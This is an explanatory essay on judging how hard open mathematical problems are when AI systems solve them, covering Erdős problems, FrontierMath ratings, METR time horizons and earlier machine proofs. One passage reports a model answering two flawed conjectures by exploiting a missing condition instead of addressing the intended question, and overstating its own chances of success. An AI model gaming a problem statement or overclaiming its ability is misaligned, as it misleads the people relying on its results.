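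The exponential curves in the two historical studies are compatible with problems that are all equally hard and also with problems whose difficulty varies enormously. If difficulty varies, mathematicians solve the easier problems first, so the remaining ones are harder on average. With constant effort, the share of the remaining problems solved each year would then fall over time. But the amount of work per year has grown, which can offset this fall. Under the gamma model, the share of problems that survive effort E is (b/(b + E))^a. Suppose the total effort on each problem after t years is b(e^(gt) − 1), so that the effort per year grows at a rate g. The share still open is then e^(−agt), which is exactly exponential. With g = 0.02, the growth rate in Hisano and Sornette's data, and a = 0.5, this share falls by 1 percent a year, the same rate as in their data.

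### How an old problem can be an easy one

The simplest reason a problem stays open for a long time is neglect. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warns about this in his public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises his point that many of the easier problems have never been studied seriously, so a problem that was open for 50 years before an AI solved it was not necessarily one that people had spent 50 years trying to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) similarly describes many of the Erdős problems solved by AI as obscure and forgotten by mathematicians until Bloom's website made them popular. It makes exceptions, most notably for Problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183.

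Neglected problems are common outside Erdős's list too. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested language models on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work to which mathematicians submit number sequences. The encyclopedia entries for 47 percent of them list no links or references. Adamczewski thinks most of the conjectures had probably received little attention.

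Neglected problems will also be overrepresented among the old problems that AI solves. Suppose half the old problems on a list have received 0.1 expert-years of work and the other half have received 100, and an AI system does the equivalent of one expert-year of work on each. With a = 1 and b = 10, it would solve about 9 percent of the first group and 0.9 percent of the second, so about 91 percent of the problems it solved would be neglected ones. In January 2026, Tao observed that solutions tended to be simpler when AI did more of the work. He attributed this partly to selection, because people can run autonomous systems cheaply on many obscure problems.

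#### Problem 728 and faulty statements

Sometimes a problem stays open because its statement is flawed. Problem 728 comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three co-authors. It asks how large a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Without further conditions the question has easy answers, because choosing very large a and b can make a + b − n huge.

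Erdős Problem #728 was about 50 years old when it was solved, but its agreed statement had existed for at most two days. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, reports that the statement on the website was vague and that the proof Barreto announced on 4 January 2026 settled only one reading of it. Other users worked out which version Erdős had probably intended and classed the proof as a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to the intended version. The answer was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean, produced a formal proof.

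The method was also close to the existing literature. Carl Pomerance had published a paper on related questions in 2015. When users of the site asked him about the AI proof, he replied on 11 January that a modification of his old argument should give a similar result, and he then wrote it up. By then, AI systems had also solved Problems 729 and 401, which can be solved by variations on the same argument. Tao thought the AI proof was the first to address Problem 728 explicitly, but he attributed this partly to the poor original formulation. Since an expert needed so little time once he knew the question, the 50 years it was open are a very bad measure of its difficulty.

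Faulty problem statements also occur elsewhere. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra compile 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies shapes with the methods of calculus. Five lacked a clear true-or-false statement that was faithful to the source. For two of these, the model correctly answered the question as written by exploiting a missing condition, but this did not solve the problem mathematicians had intended.

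#### Problem 397 and forgotten solutions

A problem may also seem to have been open longer than it was because its solution went unnoticed. Liu matched Problem 397 with a Chinese selection test from 2012, so counting it as open until January 2026 includes more than 13 years in which a solution existed. The match also gives a rough idea of the problem's difficulty, which is rarely available for an open problem. The people who set the test must have thought that a very gifted school pupil could solve it in a few hours.

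*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) explains that "open" on Bloom's website roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. This tests how easy the solution is to find. Scientific American reported that most of AI's early help with the Erdős problems was a kind of literature search.

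Enough solved problems are still labeled "open" to affect any study of how long problems have been open. Five of Khaitan and colleagues' 100 conjectures were labeled "open" although other people had already published solutions. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) used AI models to find open conjectures in mathematics papers. When a second model checked 2,261 conjectures that had passed the earlier filters, it rejected 337, or 15 percent. Either model may have made mistakes, but their disagreement shows that the label is unreliable.

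#### New tools

Sometimes people tried hard but lacked a tool that the solution needed. Mathematicians worked on the four-colour problem, which asks whether four colours suffice for any map, from 1852 until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that they do. Their proof used a computer to check a very large number of cases, so for most of those 124 years nobody could have completed it.

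The gamma model can account for a new tool by counting only the effort made since the tool arrived. Suppose that 90 of the 100 expert-years spent on the six-year-old problem came before the tool. If that earlier work doesn't help predict how people will do with the tool, E falls to 10 and the expected rate rises from 0.009 to 0.05. In practice, the earlier failures would probably still be some evidence that the problem is hard, because they rule out some easy solutions.

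AI has recently been such a tool. In January 2026, Tao estimated that AI could solve only 1 to 2 percent of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help. In August, the benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* gathered 68 open problems that looked especially difficult and interesting. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI (2026). At 1 percent a year, the expected number of solutions in that time was less than one. Some of the difference may be due to the attention that a new benchmark attracts, and these were not Wikipedia's conjectures. But the problems were less than a year older than in January, so their age can't explain the change.

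#### Remembered problems

The historical studies are also limited because they include only conjectures that people remember. Bergal notes that this could bias the results in either direction. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make waits look too short. But conjectures may also become famous because they are unusually hard, which would make waits look too long.

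Hisano and Sornette inferred that Wikipedia's list, the source of their data, leaves out many conjectures that mathematicians settled within a few years or decades. Because the number of new conjectures has grown, the share with long waits should fall at some minimum rate as the wait gets longer. Among the still-open conjectures, it fell more slowly than that. When Hisano and Sornette removed waits shorter than 20 years, the data were consistent with the minimum rate, apart from the four longest waits.

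A half-life of 117 years therefore describes conjectures notable enough for Wikipedia, not typical conjectures in research papers. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* takes conjectures from papers whether or not the conjectures are famous, and its snapshot of 21 June contains 3,030 that an AI model labelled as open. Once enough time has passed to see which conjectures people resolve, a sample like this would be better for estimating ordinary solution rates.

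### When age is a fair guide

Age is more useful for famous problems because mathematicians have worked on them more steadily. Suppose experts spend five expert-years a year on each of two problems, one 100 years old and the other ten. The totals are 500 and 50 expert-years. With a = 1 and b = 10, the expected rates are about 0.002 and 0.017, so the older problem's rate is less than an eighth of the younger one's. Mathematicians have kept returning to some old problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis and Erdős's Problem 1, which he posed in 1931.

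The date a problem was posed also has the advantage that nobody can adjust it after an AI system succeeds. A forecaster who commits to a list of problems over 50 years old can't later drop the ones AI solves by saying that they were never hard. Effort spent is far harder to measure. Few mathematicians record the hours they spend on failed attempts, and an expert who estimates the number of attempts afterwards may be influenced by knowing that a machine solved the problem.

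Even so, dates are often missing. Hisano and Sornette discarded 16 conjectures from a list of well-known ones because they couldn't establish when the conjectures were posed or resolved. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) found no date for 388 of the 717 open-problem records in AI-assisted mathematics papers. The other 329 ranged from problems more than a century old to 36 posed in 2026. Dates can also be ambiguous. Problem 728 could be dated from 1975 or from the week when the website's users agreed on what it meant.

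### Does age predict which problems AI solves?

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested whether a problem's age predicts AI success across both famous and obscure problems while holding effort constant. *OEIS Open* has much of the data needed for such a test. Adamczewski used GPT-5.5 to identify who proposed each conjecture and when, obtained a date for 489 of the 492, and measured how much attention each sequence had received in the literature.

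Any pattern with age in this set would be hard to interpret. The researchers who first assembled the conjectures told Google's Gemini model to leave out famous open problems, whose age is most likely to reflect the effort spent on them. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of the set, so a difference between years could partly be a difference between his conjectures and other people's. The measure of attention counts works that mention a sequence, but as Adamczewski points out, a paper can cite a sequence without addressing the conjecture about it.

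Khaitan and colleagues tested a different predictor, the model's own confidence. Before attempting the conjectures, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of solving each one. Its estimates averaged 62 percent for the 87 conjectures that remained after the researchers removed faulty and already solved ones, but it solved only nine, about 10 percent. The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking the conjectures. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

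The 71 percent figure is rough because there were only nine successes, and some shared a proof strategy. The model also chose the problems itself and included only those it gave at least a 50 percent chance, so the result may not hold for problems that people choose. But the researchers found that high estimates often went with mathematical structure that the model could exploit. A problem's age and the effort spent on it would not directly show whether it has such structure.

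## Experts' estimates of difficulty and importance

A mathematician who has worked on a problem usually knows more about its difficulty than anyone could infer from how long it has been open. She knows who else has tried it, where they got stuck and whether a solution seems to need a new idea. Epoch AI has collected such judgments in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved problems from research mathematics. Epoch published ratings for the early problems before anybody had solved them.

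The ratings cover difficulty, which is how much work a solution takes, separately from importance, which is how much other mathematicians would care about it. A very hard problem can interest hardly anyone, and the right person might solve an important one with only a few months of work.

### How mathematicians rate the problems

The benchmark began in early 2026 with a pilot version of 14 problems. According to *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's announcement of the pilot, professional mathematicians propose problems from their own research that they would like to see solved. Each contributor also fills in a short survey.

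Two of the survey's questions concern difficulty. One is how many mathematicians have made a serious attempt at the problem, and the answers for the pilot ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. The other is how long the mathematician best able to solve it would have to work on it full time to have a 50 percent chance of success, and those answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

The contributors warned that their time estimates were quite possibly "no better than noise". Epoch AI thinks the estimates still carry a bit of information because they range so widely. That is plausible for the highest and lowest estimates, but each contributor rated a different problem, so it's hard to tell a difficult problem from a pessimistic contributor.

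One can also check the two answers against each other. Suppose the best-placed expert would need two months for an even chance of solving the problem, and the chance of success per month is constant. If five equally capable people had each worked for two months, the probability that all five failed would be 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. If each had worked for only a week, it would be about 67 percent. A count of "serious attempts" is therefore a poor measure of effort unless one also knows how long the attempts lasted.

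For importance, Epoch AI uses four tiers, which it defined as follows when it expanded the benchmark in July 2026:

- *Moderately interesting*: the problem is at least ten years old, at least two independent teams have worked on it, and it has connections to broader questions.
- *Solid result*: strong specialists would be pleased if their typical work dealt with problems at this level.
- *Major advance*: the median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution.
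- *Breakthrough*: the median mathematician in any area would want to know about the result.

The upper three tiers depend on how other mathematicians would regard a solution. The lowest tier also uses the problem's age and the number of teams, which are proxies for difficulty, so the scale doesn't fully separate difficulty from importance. An editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, reviewed the proposals. When two tiers seemed plausible, Epoch AI tended to choose the lower one, because downgrading a problem after it was solved would be disappointing.

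### Solutions that a program can check

Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that tests proposed solutions. Some problems require a single object, such as a polynomial with a certain property, which may be very hard to find but is quick to check. Others require a method that works for every whole number. For these, the verifier tests the method on numbers that have no known answer and are too large for a brute-force search. Passing this test is strong evidence that the method works in general, but not a proof.

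This requirement excludes much of mathematics. Romik points out in the Epoch AI board's commentary that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would qualify but a proof would not. The best-known AI-assisted result of 2026 therefore could not have appeared on this benchmark.

Some of the problems may have no solution, because the object doesn't exist or is too large for the verifier. For the pilot, Epoch AI wanted problems that contributors thought had at least an 80 percent chance of being solvable as stated, though many who gave a figure between 50 and 80 percent were very unsure of it. For the larger set, it estimates that the unsolvable share is very likely at least 10 percent and probably less than 40 percent.

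An AI system's failure on an open problem is ambiguous because the problem may not be solvable. Suppose a problem has an 80 percent chance of being solvable, and an AI system would have a 50 percent chance of solving it if so. If the system fails, the probability that the problem is solvable drops to 67 percent. Some problems that look hardest after years of failed attempts may be impossible.

Epoch AI's log of changes to the set records two additions in February 2026 and an expansion to 50 problems on 31 July. On the same day, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One of these, on whether a knot can be undone by a single crossing change, had been the pilot's example of a breakthrough. In September, Epoch AI removed another problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough solution existed.

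### Caveats written in advance

Epoch AI describes the benchmark as essentially a preregistration of how interesting the problems are. In a preregistration, researchers commit to their criteria before they see the results. It also listed, before any solution arrived, the circumstances in which a solution would say less about AI than it seemed to:

- People may have contributed the conceptual part of a joint solution.
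- An existing result that the mathematicians had overlooked may have done most of the work.
- A company may have run an enormous search on conventional computers, with less mathematical insight than expected.
- The verifier may have accepted something weaker than the contributor had in mind.
- AI may be unusually good at problems whose solutions a program can check, in which case progress on the benchmark would not carry over to other mathematics.

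The first four are about single solutions, and someone can investigate them case by case. Sample bias affects every problem in the set, so no number of solutions can rule it out.

### The first solution

Will Brian of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte contributed a problem about hypergraphs, which are collections of points and groups of those points. A hypergraph contains a partition of size n if one can choose n points and some of the groups so that each chosen point lies in exactly one chosen group. The aim is to build hypergraphs with as many points as possible, each in at least one group, and no partition larger than n. For n = 20, a 64-point construction was known, but no 66-point construction was. The full problem was to find a method that improves the known lower bound by a constant factor for all but small n.

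Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* records Brian's ratings of the problem. He called it moderately interesting, estimated that 5–10 mathematicians had seriously tried it, and guessed that an expert would need 1–3 months to solve it. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, he and Paul Larson had stated the conjecture in a 2019 paper and failed to prove it then and in several later attempts.

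Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian confirmed it. Brian said he had wondered whether this approach might be possible, but that it had seemed hard to work out.

Epoch AI then ran six other models on the problem, four times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved it twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking never solved it. If the five successes had been distributed randomly across the 24 runs, the chance of all five coming from the first three models would have been about 2 percent. Models from several companies had reached the level needed to solve the problem at around the same time, so the original solution was probably not a fluke of one conversation.

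### What people and AI systems have solved

The table lists the solutions that Epoch AI recorded by name up to mid-September 2026, with the labels from its notices. A dash means that the solution's notice or problem page gives no rating.

| Problem | Importance | Serious attempts | Estimated expert time | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian's hypergraph problem | Moderately interesting | 5–10 | 1–3 months | AI |
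| Absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers | Solid result | – | – | AI |
| Polynomial for the Mathieu group M23 | Major advance | 5–10 | 3–12 months | Human (label of August 2026) |
| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | – | – | – | AI (provisional) |

The second problem concerns the 2-adic numbers, a number system in which the distance between two numbers depends on how many times 2 divides their difference. Their absolute Galois group encodes the symmetries of all polynomial equations over this system. Mathematicians had an explicit description of the corresponding group for every prime except 2. Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q2* records that David Roe, who contributed the problem, obtained an answer from Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and that David Turturean obtained one from GPT-5.5 Pro on 24 June. The verifier accepted both answers but could not prove them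 correct, so Roe and Turturean worked towards a full proof and later wrote up the solution.

M23 is one of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional cases among the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The problem was to find a polynomial whose roots have exactly this symmetry group. According to *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q* (Jackson, 2026), mathematicians solved the problem for the other 25 groups between 1984 and 1989, but M23 then remained unsolved for nearly four decades. Huang, Jackson and colleagues gave an explicit polynomial of degree 23 in *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q*.

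They had worked with AI, and one of them said it was practically impossible to sharply separate the human reasoning from the machine reasoning. Another said that some of the most important decisions were human judgments. Epoch AI credited AI only if AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas, so on 11 August it marked the problem as solved by humans.

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in half of their places. Order 668 had been the smallest size for which the existence of such a matrix was in doubt since 2005 (Eliahou, 2025, *A 64-modular Hadamard matrix of order 668*). An Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. On 12 August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. In a blog post about the result, Nechita guessed that the solution came from combining new ideas, a very strong model and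 a lot of computation, which is close to one of the caveats Epoch AI had listed.

Epoch AI says it relies heavily on solvers' accounts of their own work. An AI company's researchers may emphasise AI's contribution more than academics would, so the two labels may reflect how solvers assign credit as well as who did the work. On 16 September, Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for cases where AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and moved several problems to it without naming them in the notice. The M23 solution fits that description well. If an analysis allows only two categories, Epoch AI suggests counting such cases as AI solutions. AI could then be credited with a major advance, which the August label did not allow.

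### Did the ratings predict which problems fell?

When Brian's problem was solved, the benchmark had 15 problems. The blogger extrasmall0 counted four rated as moderately interesting, five as solid results, three as major advances and three as breakthroughs. A problem drawn at random had a 27 percent chance of coming from the lowest tier, so the first solution was only a weak test of the ratings.

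Apart from the Hadamard matrix, whose tier is missing from the table, the three later solutions came in increasing order of importance, from moderately interesting to major advance. This would make sense if more important problems tended to be harder and AI systems were improving. But three problems from three different tiers have a 1 in 6 chance of falling in that order by luck, and people made an essential contribution to the last one.

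A clear exception is the problem described in Epoch AI's *Littlewood Polynomials with Large Normalized Mahler Measure*. It asks for polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1 whose normalized Mahler measure, a measure of size, is at least 0.97. The record is 0.954. The problem is in the lowest tier of importance, but it was still open in August, when the more important M23 problem was solved. This is unsurprising, since the tiers are not meant to measure difficulty.

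There is even less evidence on whether the ratings meant to measure difficulty are informative. Brian's problem and M23 both had 5–10 serious attempts, and their time estimates, 1–3 months and 3–12 months, are well below the pilot's maximum of 3–10 years, as one would expect if the estimates were informative. But two cases can't establish that they are, particularly since Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* lists the company's own staff, not an outside mathematician, as the contributor of the M23 problem. People also choose which problems to give to AI systems, so a famous problem may be solved before an easier one because more people tried it.

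The most successful prediction was a written comment in the note accompanying the 2-adic problem, Epoch AI's *The absolute Galois group of Q2*. The contributor wrote that the last major work on descriptions of such groups dated from the 1980s and that the main difficulty was probably that the answer would be messy. He did not expect the solution to require major conceptual developments and hoped this would make the problem a good target for AI. His comment described the kind of difficulty, which may matter more for AI than the amount.

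### Working time as a scale for any task

Experts' working time is an attractive measure because it applies outside mathematics too. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses it to compare tasks that have little else in common. It records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, most of them in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model it then fits a curve:

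P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is the item response model with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. A horizon of 12 hours refers to tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, which the model may finish in minutes.

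In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it did not consider its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust either.

Estimating h from the curve requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and METR has few tasks long enough to defeat the best models. For those models, almost any large value of h fits the data about equally well, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the shape of the curve. A correction to those assumptions in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Long tasks are also expensive to time, because timing them means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each.

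Open problems have no recorded human completion times because no person has solved one, so the contributors' guesses take the place of a measurement. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, yet the model solved Brian's problem, which he thought would take an expert 1–3 months, or roughly 170 to 510 working hours.

These figures are compatible. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6 (a value chosen only for illustration), the formula gives a 9 percent chance of success on a 170-hour task and 4 percent on a 510-hour one. The chance of at least one success in four attempts would then be 14 to 32 percent, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in one of four. A model can occasionally solve a problem that takes an expert months while failing most problems of that length, so one solution isn't enough to estimate its horizon.

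### Litt's objections to time

In an interview Epoch AI published when the benchmark was new, Litt compared the open problems AI had solved so far to low- or mid-tier problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which a strong student could solve in a couple of hours. But when the interviewers asked whether he liked human time as a metric, he said it was "not a great way to think about difficulty".

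One of his reasons is that the time a problem takes depends on who works on it and how. The best students have about an hour and a half for an Olympiad problem. Many professional mathematicians would take longer, because they would lack the motivation of a contest and would try all sorts of approaches. The students know that a small set of techniques will be enough, but in research nobody knows which technique will work.

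Litt also thinks that mathematical ability has many dimensions. He knows mathematicians he considers far better than himself overall who probably couldn't have proved his theorems as quickly. Epoch AI's question partly allows for this by asking about the person most capable of solving each problem. But that person is different for each problem, so three-month estimates for a number theory problem and a topology problem don't place the two on one scale of general ability.

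Some of the time it takes to solve a problem is also spent waiting. Litt first encountered a problem in 2016, made no progress, kept it in mind and solved it in 2024. Other mathematicians supplied one ingredient of the solution only in 2023. A count of Litt's working hours would leave out their contribution, and the full eight years include long periods when he was doing something else.

Working time still has some use as a measure. A problem that would take the best-placed expert ten years is surely harder in some sense than one that would take her a week. The objections matter more when comparing estimates that are close together or that cover different kinds of work.

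### Judging difficulty afterwards

Litt suggested that the best way to judge difficulty may be to look at the finished proof. Its structure can reveal that the problem was easier than people believed. But he called this "a little dangerous" for evaluating AI, because it leads people to change their standards after a model has produced a proof, when they can easily say that the problem can't have been very hard.

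The danger is greatest if people reassess only the solved problems. For example, AI might solve 20 of 50 equally hard problems, and reviewers might lower the difficulty ratings of half of any problems they reassessed. If they reassessed only the 20 solved problems, they would lower ten ratings and leave the other 30 unchanged. Readers would then wrongly conclude that AI mostly solves the easier problems.

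Fixing the ratings in advance is a good reply to this, because others will then notice if anyone lowers a rating. Brian's problem shows both the strength and the limits of this method. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved it, Brian called the solution exciting and planned to publish it, which matched his earlier assessment. But on 31 July, Epoch AI removed the problem, saying that "in hindsight" it had never met the minimum bar for importance. By then the lowest tier required a problem to be at least ten years old, and Brian's conjecture dated from 2019. In March, Epoch AI had also removed another problem with an AI-generated solution, because it judged that no solution to that problem would be publishable in its own right.

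Both revisions changed the problems' importance ratings, not their difficulty ratings, and there may have been good reasons for them. But success rates calculated from the current list will leave out two problems that AI solved. The original ratings are public, so readers can add the two problems back.

Hindsight also provides information that no advance rating can. Bloom notes that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem until someone found a surprisingly simple proof, and he thinks some of the benchmark's problems may also look easier in hindsight. He thinks readers should look beyond the score and ask whether the methods are new and whether they solve other problems. Litt similarly writes in his commentary for the benchmark that many of the problems can only really be evaluated in retrospect.

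The advance rating shows how surprising a solution is, given what experts believed. The proof shows what the system needed to do, which is more direct evidence of whether a narrow system could have done it. It is reasonable to use both if the grounds for discounting a solution were public beforehand, as Epoch AI's five caveats were. Critics who say the M23 solution is weaker evidence about AI because people made key decisions are applying a standard from before the solution, but anyone who says the problem was never important would have to explain why nobody thought so earlier.

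Ratings made in advance are still opinions. When Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems for FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI called the approach "highly subjective" but better than having no categories.

### Prizes

A prize is also a rating fixed in advance, and the person offering it has some reason to think about the amount. Erdős's prizes reflected both how difficult and how important he thought a problem was, which Epoch AI asks about separately in its survey. He offered $500 each for the unit distance conjecture and Problem 1, but we can't tell from the amount how much was for difficulty and how much for importance.

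The sums have other limits as a scale. They reflect one man's taste, and many of his problems carry no prize. Inflation also distorts comparisons between decades, since $500 in 1970 was worth roughly eight times as much as it is today. Prizes also draw people to problems, and the problems they solve leave the list of open problems. A prize problem that remains open has therefore survived more effort and is probably harder than a similar one without a prize.

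The Millennium problems all carry the same prize, so the prize can't be used to rank them, but experts see differences between them. In his interview, Litt said that there seemed to be no ideas for proving the Hodge conjecture, a statement about geometric shapes defined by equations, and that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture about elliptic curves was in a similar position. He said mathematicians at least had a sense of what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis should look like, and he didn't find a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem totally implausible either.

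Litt gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 15 percent chance of being proved within ten years. That is about 1.6 percent a year if spread evenly, but Alpöge announced his proof before the end of 2026. The claimed proof for Navier–Stokes came the same day. Litt had picked out the right problems but was much too cautious about the timing, perhaps because he thought AI could not yet help with the main obstacles.

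## Individual open problems solved by machines, 1996 to 2026

How a machine solved a problem is often better evidence of what else it can do than the problem's date, rating or prize. Several machines that settled long-open questions could do almost nothing else, and their methods show how a narrow system can succeed where experts have failed.

### Programs built for one kind of task

In the 1930s, Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the equations say that the order and grouping of terms make no difference. The third is

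n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

where + means "or" and n means "not". The question defeated several leading logicians, including Alfred Tarski. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP proved that the three equations suffice. It combined equations to derive new ones, used some of them to simplify others, and after about eight days derived a condition that Steve Winker had already shown would complete the proof. Liu classes this as brute-force search, in which the computer worked faster than a person but proposed no new ideas. The search succeeded because the whole problem fits into three short equations. Most mathematical questions don't, so EQP could not even represent them.

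The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem dates from the 1980s, when Ronald Graham offered $100 for a solution. It asks whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, has only one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is impossible. They used a SAT solver, a program that finds values of true and false that satisfy a logical formula or shows that none exist. They gave each number a variable (true for red, false for blue) and required that the variables in each triple be neither all true nor all false. The numbers up to 7,824 have a valid colouring, but the numbers up to 7,825 do not. To show this, the researchers split the problem into about a million cases and ran them on 800 processor cores for two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

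SAT solvers have since settled other open problems, including the last unresolved case of Keller's conjecture about filling space with cubes. But each time, people first had to reduce the problem to a finite formula and find a good way to divide it into cases. Nobody knows how to do that for most conjectures about infinitely many objects.

Protein structure prediction is an open problem only in a loose sense, because it calls for a reliable method rather than the answer to one question. Biologists had sought such a method since at least 1972, when Christian Anfinsen argued in his Nobel lecture that a protein's chemical sequence determines its shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. AlphaFold is a neural network trained on about 170,000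 known structures. It compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species, because positions that change together in evolution are often close together in the folded protein. Its predictions therefore depend on decades of laboratory data about proteins. AlphaFold takes a sequence and returns coordinates, so it can't be used to prove a theorem.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) is a borderline case because it contained a language model. It was applied to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points with no three in a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. The largest known set in eight dimensions had 496 points. The researchers wrote a program that adds points one at a time and had a language model write the function that chooses each point. A second program ran each version and counted the points, and the best versions went back to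 the language model as examples. One version produced 512 points, though nobody knows whether that is the maximum. The method also works on other problems with a numerical score, but somebody has to write the scoring program.

All four systems fit N, the hypothesis that a system is strong only in one kind of task, as their builders knew from the design. A system can therefore solve a problem that has defeated experts without being broadly capable. The methods spread somewhat, but only where people adapted them to each new use.

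### Problem 1196

A general-purpose language model accepts a question as a mathematician would write it. In April 2026, Liam Price used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem 1196, a 1966 problem about the possible size of primitive sets. These are sets of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another.

Specialists who had already worked on the problem had begun by translating it into the language of probability, according to Castelvecchi (2026) in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*. ChatGPT's proof kept the original language of whole numbers, and Tao said it implicitly established a link between the numbers and probability. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared the proof's approach to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of convention and taste. Litt was less enthusiastic and called the result "reasonably interesting", though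 he would not say as much for AI's earlier solutions to Erdős problems.

According to Quanta Magazine, Price asks a chatbot for a solution, gives the solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to look for errors, and repeats this until the proof appears to work. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the final proof, so it is hard to see how he could have given mathematical guidance, and the solution probably counts as autonomous. Barreto checked the proof by having software from Math, Inc. translate it into Lean. He and Price then wrote a paper on the problem with Tao, Lichtman and others.

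### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős studied how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős showed that a suitably rescaled grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs.

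*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) is a companion paper in which nine mathematicians explain and assess the proof. In it, Noga Alon of Princeton writes that it would be fair to say everybody in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős offered $300 for an answer in 1982 and $500 by 1995. But he believed his conjecture was true, and Bloom thinks most people had therefore tried to prove it and spent little time looking for a counterexample.

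#### How the counterexample works

The proof starts from Erdős's square grid. If points in the plane are treated as complex numbers, the grid points are the Gaussian integers, a + bi with a and b whole. Two grid points are √m apart if their difference a + bi satisfies a² + b² = m. Some values of m allow many such differences. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², which gives 16 differences, counting changes of sign and order. Dividing every coordinate by √65 puts all these pairs one unit apart.

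Such values of m come from primes that split into two factors among the Gaussian integers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and the ratio of the two factors, (3 + 4i)/5, has length 1. Using more primes produces more numbers of length 1 but requires a larger grid with more points.

The natural generalisation is to replace the Gaussian integers with a larger number system and let the grid grow as before. Will Sawin of Princeton explains in the companion paper that this gives Erdős's bound again whichever system one chooses, so a mathematician who tried it would have seen no reason to continue. OpenAI's model instead kept the set of primes fixed and let the number system grow.

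The companion paper gives a simplified version that needs only one prime, such as 101. In a suitable number system, each number has f complex coordinates, and 101 splits into f pairs of factors. One takes k factors from each pair, which can be done in k + 1 ways, so there are (k + 1)^f combinations overall. These combinations fall into at most r^(2f) classes, where r is a bound on the complexity of the number system. At least one class must therefore contain (k + 1)^f / r^(2f) combinations or more. Comparing the members of that class produces at least u^f numbers of length 1, where

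u = (k + 1)/r²

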